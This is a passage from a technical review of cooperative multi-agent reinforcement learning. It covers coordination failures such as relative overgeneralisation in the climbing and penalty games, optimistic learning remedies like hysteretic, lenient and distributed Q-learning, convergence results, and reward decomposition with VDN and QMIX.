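The penalty game with k = 0 has two best joint actions, (a, a) and (c, c), and each agent can correctly learn that a and c are each worth 10 if its partner plays the same action. But if one agent picks a and the other picks c, they get nothing. The agents therefore need some way to agree on the same equilibrium, in addition to accurate individual values. Matignon and colleagues call this the Pareto-selection problem. It arises only if mixing the equilibria lowers the payoff. With k = 10, every combination of a and c would give 10, so the agents would not need to agree.

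Sheng and colleagues give an example in which agents can fail to coordinate even though they know the value of every joint action. Two agents both know that (0, 1) and (1, 0) are the best joint actions, and each considers them equally likely. When they act separately, each picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, so half the time they choose (0, 0) or (1, 1), which are worse.

Random rewards make it harder for an agent to work out why a payoff changed. In one variant of the climbing game, (b, b) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of a steady 7. An obvious remedy for relative overgeneralisation, remembering only the best payoff each action has produced, fails in this variant. An agent using it would correctly prefer a in the original game, where 11 beats 7, but would prefer b here because 14 beats 11.

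The last problem, which Matignon and colleagues call alter-exploration, grows with the size of the team. If ten agents each explore 5% of the time, at least one explores on 40% of steps. Suppose the team gets 11 if all ten choose a and −30 if anyone explores by choosing another action. Even if every agent has already learned to play a, the other nine all choose it only 63% of the time. The tenth agent's expected payoff from a is then $0.63 \times 11 - 0.37 \times 30 \approx -4.2$. Any action with a guaranteed payoff of zero would look better, so the agent could abandon a correct policy because of its teammates' exploration, which was meant to be temporary.

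These problems can compound. Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to larger teams, with a penalty of 100 when too few agents chose the best action. Plain independent Q-learning found a best joint action in every run with two to five agents. When they made the reward for the inferior equilibrium random, Q-learning still succeeded in 98% of runs with three agents but only 6% with four.

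### What deep learners do in these games

Papoudakis and colleagues included both games in the EPyMARL benchmark. Each episode repeated the game for 25 steps, so a team that always plays the best joint action earns $25 \times 11 = 275$ in the climbing game and $25 \times 10 = 250$ in the penalty game. The agents in the table shared network weights.

| Game | Best possible | IQL | IPPO | MAPPO | VDN | QMIX |
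|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 275 | 195 | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| Penalty, k = 0 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Penalty, k = −25, −50, −75 or −100 | 250 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

IPPO earned exactly 175 in all five runs of the climbing game, which is 25 times the payoff of 7 for (b, b). It reached (b, b) every time, as expected from the payoffs. MAPPO did the same, and its critic had no extra information because the game has only one state. In the penalty game, the agents found the best joint action with k = 0 but settled for the safe payoff of 2 at all four negative values of k tested. These values are all far below −8, the point below which b has the highest expected payoff against a random partner.

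The table makes IQL, VDN and QMIX look better at the climbing game than they were. Papoudakis and colleagues report the best of 100 tests during training, and for VDN and QMIX that test was a fluke. The two algorithms' average return over all 100 tests was 125.5, exactly what a team would get by scoring 175 once and 125, the return for (c, c), in the other 99 tests. Their results are identical, including the spread between runs, so the exceptional test probably came at the very start, before either had learned anything.

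IQL's score of 195 is similar. Its margin matches a standard deviation, although the paper labels its margins as 95% confidence intervals. If each run played the same joint action throughout the test, the only returns that fit the mean and standard deviation are 275, 275, 175, 125 and 125. On that assumption, two runs played the optimum, (a, a), in that test, but no run can have played it in more than a test or two. Each test at 275 instead of 125 would add 1.5 points to a run's average over training, and the runs' averages were all close to 134.65, with a margin of only 0.63.

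With separate weights, IQL's best score was 150 in every run, or 6 per step. The agents earn 6 when one has switched to b and the other still plays c, which is halfway to (b, b). The second switch requires a more predictable partner than the first did, and a replay buffer full of earlier, more random play could delay that second switch.

A few algorithms occasionally did better. COMA seems to have found (a, a) in one of its five runs and stayed there. In the penalty game with k = −25, one of five IPPO runs with separate weights found a best joint action, but none did with larger penalties.

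A penalty of −100 doesn't make the game unsolvable for independent learners. Matignon and colleagues' tabular Q-learners found a best joint action in 97% of runs with that penalty, using the exploration schedule that worked best. Their agents chose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ starts high, which makes play almost random, and falls by a fixed percentage after every round. In a separate test of 1,000 runs per schedule, with 3,000 rounds each and a starting temperature of 5,000, the success rate depended heavily on how fast the temperature fell:

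| Fall in temperature per round | Runs that found a best joint action |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 61.7% |
| 0.5% | 84% |
| 0.3% | 96.6% |
| 0.2% | 73.4% |

If the temperature falls by 10% each round, exploration ends after about a hundred rounds, before the agents have learned much. If it falls by 0.2%, the temperature is still about 12 at the end, so the agents are still exploring heavily. Claus and Boutilier argue that gradual cooling can work because the agents explore at the same time less and less often. Part of the failure in the EPyMARL penalty games may therefore come from exploration settings rather than from independent learning. Exploration settings are a less convincing explanation for the climbing game, where Matignon and colleagues' Q-learners found (a, a) in only 16% of runs even after tuning. Several changes to the update rule raise that rate to 100%.

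### What the convergence proofs guarantee

Theorists have shown that independent policy gradients converge in a class of games that includes teams with a shared reward. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, call a game a Markov potential game if a single function $\Phi$ tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever agent $i$ changes its policy from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$ while the others keep theirs, written $\pi_{-i}$, its expected return $V_i$ changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$:

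$$V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

If all agents receive the same reward, the team's expected return can serve as $\Phi$, and the independent learners together behave like a single learner increasing $\Phi$ step by step. The agents update at the same time, but this does no harm if their steps are small enough.

The proof assumes that every agent sees the full state, stores its policy as a table of probabilities, knows its gradient exactly and updates at the same time as the others. Under these conditions, the team needs at most a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ to reach a joint policy from which no agent could gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing only its own policy. If the agents have to estimate their gradients from experience, the bound becomes proportional to $1/\epsilon^6$, so making $\epsilon$ ten times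 smaller multiplies it by a million.

These bounds are far too loose to predict training times. The exact-gradient bound also grows with the number of states and contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^5$, which is ten billion for a discount factor of 0.99. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) removed the explicit dependence on the number of states. An ordinary policy gradient weights each state by how often the team visits it, so agents learn slowly in rarely visited states. In the paper's algorithm, each agent instead improves its policy in every state separately, with a penalty for moving far from its previous policy. The paper also proved a bound of $1/\epsilon^5$ on the number of samples when the agents estimate values with linear functions instead of tables. Neither proof covers IPPO, which uses neural networks and clipping,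 and whose agents often can't observe the full state.

But even if they did, they would guarantee only a Nash equilibrium, and (b, b) is one. Leonardos and colleagues note that the agents converge to a stationary point of $\Phi$, which need not be its maximum. For a single agent with a tabular policy, any policy that can't be improved by a small step is optimal. In a team, this holds only for each agent separately, with its teammates' policies fixed. At (b, b), each agent is playing the best reply to the other, so the theorem is satisfied even though the team earns 7 instead of 11.

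### Does this happen outside small games?

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues questioned whether relative overgeneralisation matters in practice, because IPPO won battles on hard StarCraft maps that supposedly required coordination. They suggested that a long battle may break one difficult simultaneous choice into a sequence of easier ones.

The climbing game shows how that could work. Suppose agent 1 chooses first and agent 2 sees its choice. If agent 1 plays a, agent 2 only has to learn that a yields 11, b yields −30 and c yields 0. It can learn its best replies to b and c in the same way. Actions a, b and c are then worth 11, 7 and 5 to agent 1, so it will choose a.

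Palmer and colleagues found evidence for this idea in a grid game they built around the climbing game's payoffs. Two firefighters move around the grid, and each makes one irrevocable choice that decides the outcome. The agents, which were independent Q-learners with modified update rules, mostly learned the better joint policies when they could see each other while choosing, but the same algorithms settled on worse ones when the agents had to choose out of each other's sight.

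Acting in sequence doesn't help if the agents must still choose simultaneously at one of the steps, without knowing each other's choice. Matignon and colleagues tested this in a game where agent 1 first decides between a safe route, which gives a reward of 7, and a route on which both agents must then choose matching actions. With no penalty for a mismatch, plain Q-learning always found the best outcome. With a penalty of 100, it found that outcome in 6% of runs and took the safe route in the rest.

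Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also found that IPPO can suffer from relative overgeneralisation, as many value decomposition methods do. It did so in Stag Hunt, a hunting task with a penalty of 2 for failed cooperation. If a joint capture earned a reward of 10, for instance, and a lone attempt received the penalty of 2, attempting a capture would be worthwhile only if a partner joined in more than one time in six. Agents that move at random may coordinate less often than that, and then they learn to stop trying.

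Sheng and colleagues used a task called Particle Gather, in which two particles have to reach a landmark at the same time. Separate agents control each particle's horizontal and vertical movement, and a particle that arrives alone incurs a loss. Several methods with centralised training learned to keep the particles away from the landmark.

The penalty for acting alone may explain why results on these tasks differ so much from those on StarCraft. SMAC rewards damage and kills, so a unit that attacks before its teammates are ready usually still earns something. Level-Based Foraging doesn't penalize agents for failing to lift food, and the warehouse robots lose nothing by trying. IPPO's good scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on tasks that penalize lone attempts. Adding such a penalty to SMAC or foraging and gradually increasing it would show how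 large it can get before IPPO's agents stop cooperating.

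## Which changes to independent learning lead agents to the better joint action?

In the climbing game, an independent learner abandons the best joint action because it lowers its estimate of its own action's value when its partner's exploration causes a penalty. Most remedies make the agents optimistic by giving good outcomes more weight than bad ones, on the assumption that a bad outcome was probably a teammate's mistake. The agents still learn only from their own actions and the shared reward, but they can overvalue an action that earned a high reward by chance.

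### Ignoring penalties altogether

Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000, is the most optimistic method. An agent's estimate can rise but never fall:

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max\left(Q_i(s,a_i),\ r + \gamma \max_{u} Q_i(s',u)\right)$$

The estimates start at the lowest possible reward. In the climbing game, agent 1's values for actions a, b and c end up at 11, 7 and 5, and agent 2's at 11, 7 and 6, so both choose a. A partner can't undo this by exploring, however long it continues.

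This rule alone wouldn't solve the penalty game, where a and c both reach a value of 10, so one agent could still choose a while the other chooses c. Lauer and Riedmiller therefore added a second rule, that an agent keeps its current action until another action has a strictly higher value. The first time both agents happen to play a, they receive a reward of 10 and both switch to a. When c later also reaches 10, its value is no higher than a's, so neither agent switches.

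Lauer and Riedmiller proved that the method finds an optimal joint policy if every agent sees the full state and the environment is deterministic. The proof fails when rewards or transitions are random, because the method never lowers a value estimate, so each estimate reflects the luckiest outcome seen.

### Learning more slowly from bad outcomes

Matignon and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2007, hysteretic Q-learning, which uses a smaller learning rate for decreases than for increases. If $\delta = r + \gamma \max_u Q_i(s',u) - Q_i(s,a_i)$ is the difference between the new target and the old estimate, the update is

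$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \begin{cases} Q_i(s,a_i) + \alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \geq 0 \\ Q_i(s,a_i) + \beta\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0 \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } \beta < \alpha$$

Suppose agent 1 values action a at 5 in the climbing game, plays it and receives −30 because its partner was exploring b, a difference of −35. Plain Q-learning with $\alpha = 0.1$ lowers the value to 1.5, while a hysteretic learner with $\beta = 0.01$ lowers it only to 4.65. If the next attempt earns 11, the hysteretic estimate rises to about 5.29, above its original value of 5, while the plain estimate recovers only to 2.45.

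With small learning rates, the estimate settles where the upward and downward pulls balance. Against a partner that plays at random, agent 1's value for a satisfies

$$(11 - Q) + 0.1\,(-30 - Q) + 0.1\,(0 - Q) = 0$$

which gives about 6.7. The same calculation gives 4.8 for b and 4.2 for c. Action a, which had the lowest average payoff, now has the highest value. For both agents to prefer a in this way, $\beta$ has to be less than about a seventh of $\alpha$.

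Random rewards require the opposite setting, with a larger $\beta$ relative to $\alpha$. In the variant where (b, b) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability, agents that always play b would value it at $14 / 1.1 \approx 12.7$ with these learning rates. This is more than the 11 they could get from (a, a), although (b, b) earns only 7 on average. Bringing the value below 11 would require $\beta$ to be above about $0.27\alpha$, almost twice the limit for overcoming the penalties. No single ratio therefore meets both conditions, and whether the agents find (a, a) depends on which good outcome they reach first.

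### Forgiveness that fades, and counting successes

Lenient learning changes the degree of optimism over time. Early penalties mostly come from exploration, so ignoring them does little harm, but later the agent needs accurate averages. In the version that Palmer and colleagues describe, each pair of observation $o$ and action $a$ has a temperature $\mathcal{T}(o,a)$, which falls every time the agent encounters the pair. The agent ignores a decrease with probability

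$$l(o,a) = 1 - e^{-K\,\mathcal{T}(o,a)}$$

where $K$ is a constant. With $K = 1$, a temperature of 2 means that the agent ignores 86% of decreases, and a temperature of 0.1 means that it ignores about 10%. Leniency has to fade in step with exploration, which makes the method hard to tune.

Another way to detect luck is to count how often an action's best reward occurs. The frequency maximum Q-value method (FMQ), which Kapetanakis and Kudenko proposed in 2002, favours actions that earn their best reward often. In the recursive version by Matignon and colleagues, the agent keeps an ordinary average $Q(a)$, the best reward so far $Q_{\max}(a)$, and a running estimate $F(a)$ of how frequently that best reward occurs. It rates the action by

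$$E(a) = (1 - F(a))\,Q(a) + F(a)\,Q_{\max}(a)$$

A new best reward resets $F$ to 1. After that, $F$ moves a little towards 1 when the best reward recurs and towards 0 when it doesn't.

If both agents keep playing b in the variant with the random 14, the average is 7, the best reward is 14 and its frequency approaches 0.5, so the rating is 10.5. If both keep playing a, every reward is 11, so the rating is 11. The method ranks the two joint actions correctly, but only by half a point. If (b, b) paid 16 or −2, with the same average of 7, its rating would be 11.5 and the agents would choose (b, b) over (a, a).

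### How often the agents find the optimum

Matignon and colleagues compared these methods over 500 trials per game, each lasting 1,000 to 5,000 rounds. A trial counted as a success if the agents' preferred joint action at the end was optimal. In the last column, every joint action has a random reward. They left out lenient learning because of the tuning problem and because earlier results had shown it to be equivalent to FMQ.

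| Method | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | Climbing, random reward for (b, b) | Climbing, all rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 97% | 16% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 7% | Not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

In the fully random game, a mismatch between a and b gives a reward of 5 or −65. With the learning rate of 0.1 used for recursive FMQ, a single reward of −65 lowers an average of 11 to 3.4. This may explain why counting successes isn't always enough there, even though a still has the higher long-run rating.

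Matignon and colleagues tuned exploration separately for each method, so the table shows each one near its best. Plain Q-learning depends heavily on this tuning, as shown by its results in the penalty game with different cooling schedules. Hysteretic learning also needed exploration that faded gradually, and the right $\beta$ depends on how much the teammates explore. Distributed Q-learning and recursive FMQ succeeded with a constant exploration rate, which makes them much easier to use.

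More agents make random rewards harder to interpret. In the four-agent penalty game with a random reward for the inferior equilibrium, recursive FMQ found a best joint action in 92% of trials, compared with 14% for hysteretic learning, 6% for plain Q-learning and 0% for distributed Q-learning. But recursive FMQ works only in single-state games.

Choosing a method is harder for games with several states. In the game where agent 1 first chooses between a safe route and a risky one, distributed and hysteretic Q-learning always found the best outcome, despite a penalty of 100 for mismatched actions. When the safe route's reward was either 14 or 0 instead of always 7, hysteretic learners succeeded in 39% of trials, plain Q-learners in 12% and distributed learners in none.

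Matignon and colleagues also tested a pursuit task in which two predators earned 10 for a joint capture and lost 50 for colliding or for attacking without support. After training, hysteretic learners made about 40 captures per 1,000 steps and distributed learners about 25. Plain Q-learners made the fewest captures but also incurred the fewest penalties, with 2,325 over the last 1,000 tests, compared with 3,333 for hysteretic and 6,109 for distributed learners. For physical robots, the extra captures might not be worth the extra collisions.

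### Optimism in deep Q-learning

Omidshafiei and colleagues applied the hysteretic rule to recurrent Q-networks in 2017, and Palmer and colleagues added leniency to DQN the following year. In lenient DQN, the replay buffer stores the leniency value with each transition, so the agent is still likely to ignore a penalty from early in training when it replays it much later.

Palmer and colleagues tested both ideas in their firefighter game, where each agent makes one irrevocable choice of equipment. The agents earn 0.8 if both choose explosive devices, 0.6 if both choose fire extinguishers and 0.4 if both choose fire blankets. They earn −1 if one chooses an explosive device and the other an extinguisher. In one variant, two extinguishers earn 1 in 60% of episodes and 0 in the rest, so the average is still 0.6. The researchers ran each method 30 times per setting.

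With fixed rewards, lenient learners and hysteretic learners with $\beta = 0.5\alpha$ mostly learned to choose explosives, even when they couldn't see each other's choice. With $\beta = 0.9\alpha$, the hysteretic learners drifted towards choosing blankets. A ratio of 0.5 would have been too high for the climbing game, but the penalty here is much smaller relative to the best reward.

Random rewards again misled the more optimistic hysteretic learners into choosing extinguishers more often. Lenient learners coped better, but they struggled when all the rewards were random and the agents chose out of sight of each other. They also had little success once ten moving civilians blocked their paths. When their temperatures cooled quickly, leniency faded early and later periods of poor coordination lowered their value estimates for the explosives, but when the temperatures cooled slowly, the agents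 still hadn't settled after 10,000 episodes.

In response, Palmer and colleagues proposed negative update intervals, which remove failed coordination from the training data. For each type of equipment $u$, the agent tracks the best total reward it has earned, $r_u^{\max}$, and a lower limit $r_u^{\min}$, which starts at the same level and gradually falls. An episode with total reward $R$ enters the replay buffer only if

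$$R \geq \max\left(r_u^{\min},\ \bar{R}_u - \text{SD}_u\right)$$

where $\bar{R}_u$ and $\text{SD}_u$ are the mean and standard deviation of recent rewards with that equipment. The limit falls only after episodes that come close to the best reward, so a run of failures doesn't lower it. The aim is to keep ordinary bad luck in the data and leave out the −1 episodes.

Agents trained this way mostly converged on explosives with both fixed and random rewards, including when they chose out of each other's sight. A few runs did worse when all the rewards were random. The rule can also discard episodes that earned little only by chance. If both agents always chose extinguishers in the 60–40 variant, the mean would be 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so the threshold would be at least 0.11 and the rule would leave out episodes that earned 0. The method also requires grouping episodes by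 the choice made. Palmer and colleagues grouped them by equipment, but most tasks have no such obvious label.

### Removing negative advantages

For policy gradients, the corresponding change takes one line of code. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, replace every negative advantage with zero before the PPO update:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} \leftarrow \max(\hat{A}_{i,t},\ 0)$$

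An action then becomes more likely after a better result than expected, but a worse result doesn't directly make it less likely.

When both agents play the climbing game at random, a critic that has learned the average payoff predicts −3.44. If agent 1 plays a, its advantage is 14.44, −26.56 or 3.44, depending on agent 2's action, and the average is −2.89. Setting the negative advantage to zero raises this average to 5.96, above the 5.11 for c. Action b briefly has a higher average, 6.63, but as the team's results improve and the critic's prediction rises, rewards of 5, 6 and 7 stop producing positive advantages before 11 does.

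In the repeated version of the game, the modified algorithm earned the maximum return of 275, compared with 175 for MAPPO. It also earned the maximum in the penalty game for all five values of k, including −100. Zhao and colleagues then tested it in Overcooked and on simulated robots in which different agents control different joints. It beat MAPPO and two related policy gradient methods on 13 of 19 tasks and matched the strongest baselines on the rest. On the robot tasks, it learned more slowly at first because it discards the information in negative advantages.

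The algorithm is a version of MAPPO, but the agents in these experiments saw the full state, so the centralised critic had no extra information. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to how the same change would affect IPPO under full observability, but not under partial observability.

The matrix game results are strong evidence that the method overcomes relative overgeneralisation. The robot task results are weaker evidence, because discarding negative advantages may also help an agent that has no teammates. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier single-agent work that clipped or reversed negative advantages to preserve exploration. Testing the method on a single agent that controls the whole robot would show how much of the gain depends on teamwork.

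Optimistic Q-learning didn't do as well in the same study. Zhao and colleagues ran hysteretic DQN in Overcooked with several degrees of optimism, and the most optimistic version had the highest Q-values and the worst performance. Q-learning builds each target from its own estimates, so an overestimate raises others. The policy gradient method computes advantages from fresh experience, which limits this effect.

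It can still reinforce a joint action because of lucky rewards. If two agents settle on (b, b), whose reward is random, and the critic predicts 7, a reward of 14 gives an advantage of 7, while the negative advantage from a reward of 0 is removed, so every update favours b. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest shrinking negative advantages instead of removing them, but they didn't test that with random rewards.

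### Methods with convergence guarantees

Theorists have looked for algorithms with provable guarantees when agents share nothing during training, not even network weights. *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Su and Lu, 2024) surveys this work.

The simplest change is to have agents take turns learning. In multi-agent alternate Q-learning (MA2QL), one agent updates its Q-function while the others keep theirs fixed, so each learner faces a stationary environment. The agents are then guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium if each collects fresh data at every turn. In the climbing game, however, that equilibrium can be the suboptimal (b, b).

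Ideal independent Q-learning (I2Q) uses optimism instead. Each agent learns a value $Q_i^{ss}(s,s')$ for moving from one state to the next:

$$Q_i^{ss}(s,s') \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{s''} Q_i^{ss}(s',s'')$$

For each of its own actions, the agent then finds the reachable next state with the highest value and learns as if its teammates would always bring that state about. I2Q converges to the optimal joint policy if the environment is deterministic and all agents see the state. *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2025) builds on I2Q for tasks in which agents can't see the true state.

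Jiang and Lu (2023), in *Best Possible Q-Learning*, extended the guarantee to random environments. Their algorithm, BQL, separates luck from coordination by averaging over the environment's randomness before it takes a maximum over the teammates' behaviour:

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max\left(Q_i(s,a_i),\ \sum_{s'} \tilde{P}_i(s' \mid s,a_i)\left(r + \gamma \max_{u} Q_i(s',u)\right)\right)$$

Here $\tilde{P}_i$ contains the transition probabilities for one fixed behaviour of the teammates. In the variant of the climbing game with the random 14, suppose agent 2 plays b for a long stretch and then plays a for another. Agent 1's average reward for b in the first stretch is 7, and its average reward for a in the second is 11. The maximum is taken over these two averages, so the lucky 14 no longer matters.

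To collect this data, the agents hold their policies fixed for a stretch, each with random changes in some states, and store the data from each stretch in its own buffer. The proof requires that the estimates start at the minimum return, that every agent sees the state, and that the buffers eventually cover all the teammates' possible deterministic behaviours. It also assumes a single optimal joint policy, although Jiang and Lu give a way to handle ties.

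The coverage condition is demanding. Ideally, BQL has one small buffer for every joint action, which means 256 buffers for four agents with four actions each. Jiang and Lu find that BQL needs about as much experience as learning the values of joint actions directly. Each agent's table stays small, but the experience it needs still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Jiang and Lu tested BQL on 20 randomly generated games with four agents and 30 states, and it came very close to the optimal return. Plain and hysteretic Q-learning did about equally badly, and MA2QL fell short of the optimum. Buffers that were too small gave inaccurate averages, while large ones left too little time to cover different behaviours.

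The neural network version uses a single replay buffer, like IQL, instead of separate buffers, and relies on the teammates' changing policies to supply different behaviours. Old experience misleads plain IQL, but it is useful here because it may include a period when the teammates played well. The guarantee no longer applies unless the buffer covers all possible behaviours. This version also lets estimates fall slowly, because preventing any decrease caused severe overestimation.

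In one test of the neural version of BQL, three agents moved along a line. The highest reward was in a narrow region surrounded by an area with no reward, and a lower reward was available further out. At each step, an agent's position could randomly flip to the other side. Independent Q-learners always settled for the lower reward, earning about 30 out of a possible 100. BQL reached the best region in more than four of its eight runs at every level of randomness. It also generally outperformed the other Q-learning methods on StarCraft, where agents did not share weights. These comparisons provide no evidence about IPPO.

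Guarantees for policy gradients are weaker. Decentralised policy optimisation (DPO) divides a lower bound on the team's improvement into one term per agent:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{old}}) \geq \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{1}{N}L_i - M\sqrt{D_i} - C D_i\right]$$

$L_i$ is the gain predicted from agent $i$'s update, $D_i$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between its old and new policies in any state, and $M$ and $C$ are constants. Each agent can maximise its own term independently, and the team's return then never falls.

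However, this doesn't ensure that the return rises. For small updates, $L_i$ and $\sqrt{D_i}$ both shrink in proportion to the step size, so when $M$ is large, the best choice can be to leave the policy unchanged. Sun and colleagues' bound for clipped updates has the same problem. The practical version of DPO replaces the constants with coefficients that adapt during training, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it. A later method, TVPO, measures policy change by total variation distance and also guarantees steady improvement, but the joint policy it reaches may be suboptimal. Jiang and colleagues list as an open problem finding a decentralised policy gradient method that provably reaches the optimum.

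### Searching over possible next states

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply I2Q's idea without learning values for pairs of states. In their method, MaxMax Q-learning (MMQ), each agent trains two networks to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles of every coordinate of the next state. It then samples 15 states from that range, adds the one that actually occurred, and uses the best of them in its Q-learning target:

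$$y = \max_{\hat{s}'}\left[R_i(s,\hat{s}') + \gamma \max_{a_i'} Q_i(\hat{s}',a_i')\right]$$

where $R_i$ is a learned reward model. The first maximum stands for the teammates' best response and the second for the agent's own next choice.

The theory assumes a deterministic environment, smooth rewards and values, and sampled states that can occur. If the best sampled state is always within $\epsilon$ of the true best one, the error in the Q-values is at most $K\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ for some constant $K$. In practice, some sampled states may be impossible, because the networks predict each coordinate separately and can combine values that never occur together. The agent would then be optimistic about a state that no teammate could bring about.

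Zhu and colleagues compared MMQ with I2Q and with independent and hysteretic versions of DDPG, an actor-critic relative of Q-learning for continuous actions. In the landmark tasks, two agents had to enter a target area together, and the team received a penalty if only one entered. The table gives mean returns over eight runs, with 95% confidence intervals. Higher (less negative) returns are better.

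| Task | MMQ | Hysteretic DDPG | Independent DDPG | I2Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark, penalty of 0.2 | −15.7 ± 1.8 | −19.1 ± 1.6 | −30.9 ± 12.8 | −33.2 ± 11.8 |
| Landmark, penalty of 0.5 | −18.0 ± 2.2 | −50.1 ± 13.2 | −60.3 ± 0.1 | −60.5 ± 0.7 |
| Two predators, one prey | −35.3 ± 0.4 | −49.4 ± 7.2 | −56.6 ± 0.1 | −56.7 ± 0.1 |
| Simulated running robot, two agents | −134.1 ± 16.1 | −152.7 ± 10.3 | −163.8 ± 9.6 | −140.9 ± 8.6 |

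Raising the penalty for entering alone from 0.2 to 0.5 barely affected MMQ, but it made the hysteretic learners fail in most runs and the independent learners in essentially all of them. On versions of the tasks without a strong penalty for acting alone, MMQ only matched the other methods, so its advantage seems to come from handling failed coordination rather than from better learning in general. Zhu and colleagues didn't test IPPO, so it's unknown whether it would fail at the same penalty.

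## What do partial observability and a shared reward cost agents that learn alone?

Optimistic learning deals with penalties from a teammate's mistakes, but independent learners have two other problems. An agent's reward includes everything its teammates earned or lost, even when the agent played no part, and the agent often can't see what they did. Researchers designed VDN, QMIX and COMA largely to divide the shared reward among agents. To cope with limited observation, they give agents a memory or train them with a centralised critic.

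### Noise from teammates

Suppose each of ten agents contributes an amount to the team reward that varies independently, with a variance of 1. The other nine agents then add noise with a variance of 9 to each agent's learning signal. The noise averages out, so an agent can still learn which of its actions is better, but it learns slowly. To estimate an action's average reward with a standard error of 0.1, it would need 1,000 samples of the team reward, compared with 100 samples of its own contribution.

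Learning is even harder if the team earns a reward only when every agent acts correctly. If ten agents each choose between two actions at random, they all choose correctly once in 1,024 attempts on average. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), which introduced MADDPG, proves that in a simple game with two actions per agent, the chance that a sampled update points in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents.

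*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) measured the effect of team size on groups of language models. The noise in an estimate of one agent's own contribution was 0.41 times the noise in the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine. A less noisy signal didn't improve training with three agents, but with nine, agents trained on one beat those trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons.

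Small teams may therefore lose little by sharing a reward. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* trained independent learners on two-player Space Invaders, once with individual rewards and once with the sum of both players' rewards. The shared reward did not hurt performance. However, both players could see the whole game, so neither had to guess where a reward had come from.

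### The lazy agent

A shared reward can also teach an agent to do nothing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* with a two-player football team rewarded by the number of goals it scores. Suppose one player scores on 30% of shots and the other on 10%. Each time the weaker player takes a shot that the stronger one could have taken, the team scores 0.2 fewer goals on average. The weaker player learns to stop shooting and so never improves.

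Sunehag and colleagues found "lazy agents" when a single centralised learner chose both agents' actions. One agent learned a useful policy, and the other stayed idle because its exploration hindered the first. Independent learners could become lazy for the same reason, but the paper emphasises a different problem for them, which is that they receive spurious rewards caused by teammates' actions they can't observe.

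The experiments used three two-player games in mazes, where each agent saw only two squares to either side and four ahead. In Fetch, the team earned 3 points when an agent picked up an object and 5 when an agent brought it back. In Switch, the agents had to get past each other in narrow corridors. Different maps brought the total to seven tasks, and the researchers ran each method ten times per task for 50,000 episodes. VDN did much better than independent and centralised learners, even without extras such as shared weights. The paper gives the scores only as charts, scaled to the best method on each task.

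One teammate adds little noise, so the narrow field of view probably explains much of VDN's advantage. Even with VDN, an agent could become lazy on the one-corridor Fetch map unless the two agents shared weights. VDN's lead over IQL was much less consistent on later benchmarks, as the EPyMARL results showed.

Rewarding each agent for its own contribution would remove the noise, and sometimes this works. In *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026), drones with a shared reward fell far behind drones with individual rewards as the grid and the team grew. But individual rewards can change the goal. In Checkers, Sunehag and colleagues' third game, one player earns the team 10 points for an apple and the other earns 1. If the second player were rewarded only for its own apples, it would eat them, and the team would get 9 points less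 for each one than if the first player had eaten it.

### How VDN and QMIX divide the reward

VDN learns the division from the team reward. It trains one network per agent so that their outputs add up to the team's value:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(h_1,h_2,a_1,a_2) = Q_1(h_1,a_1) + Q_2(h_2,a_2)$$

The Q-learning target applies only to the sum. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own network, which also maximises the sum.

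Take a single step of a game like Fetch, in which agent 1 can pick up an object for 3 points and agent 2 can deliver one for 5:

| Team reward | Agent 2 delivers | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks up | 8 | 3 |
| Agent 1 waits | 5 | 0 |

If agent 2 delivers half the time, an independent agent 1 values picking up at 5.5 and waiting at 2.5. The ranking is correct, but every sample differs from the estimate by 2.5, and the estimates change whenever agent 2's policy does. VDN can set $Q_1$ to 3 for picking up, $Q_2$ to 5 for delivering and both to 0 for waiting. The sums match the team reward exactly for all four pairs of actions, so agent 2's choices no longer affect the values agent 1 learns. In the Fetch game, Sunehag and colleagues' trained network largely separated the value of one player's pick-ups and deliveries from the other's, although the team shared every reward.

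QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network, which has to satisfy

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

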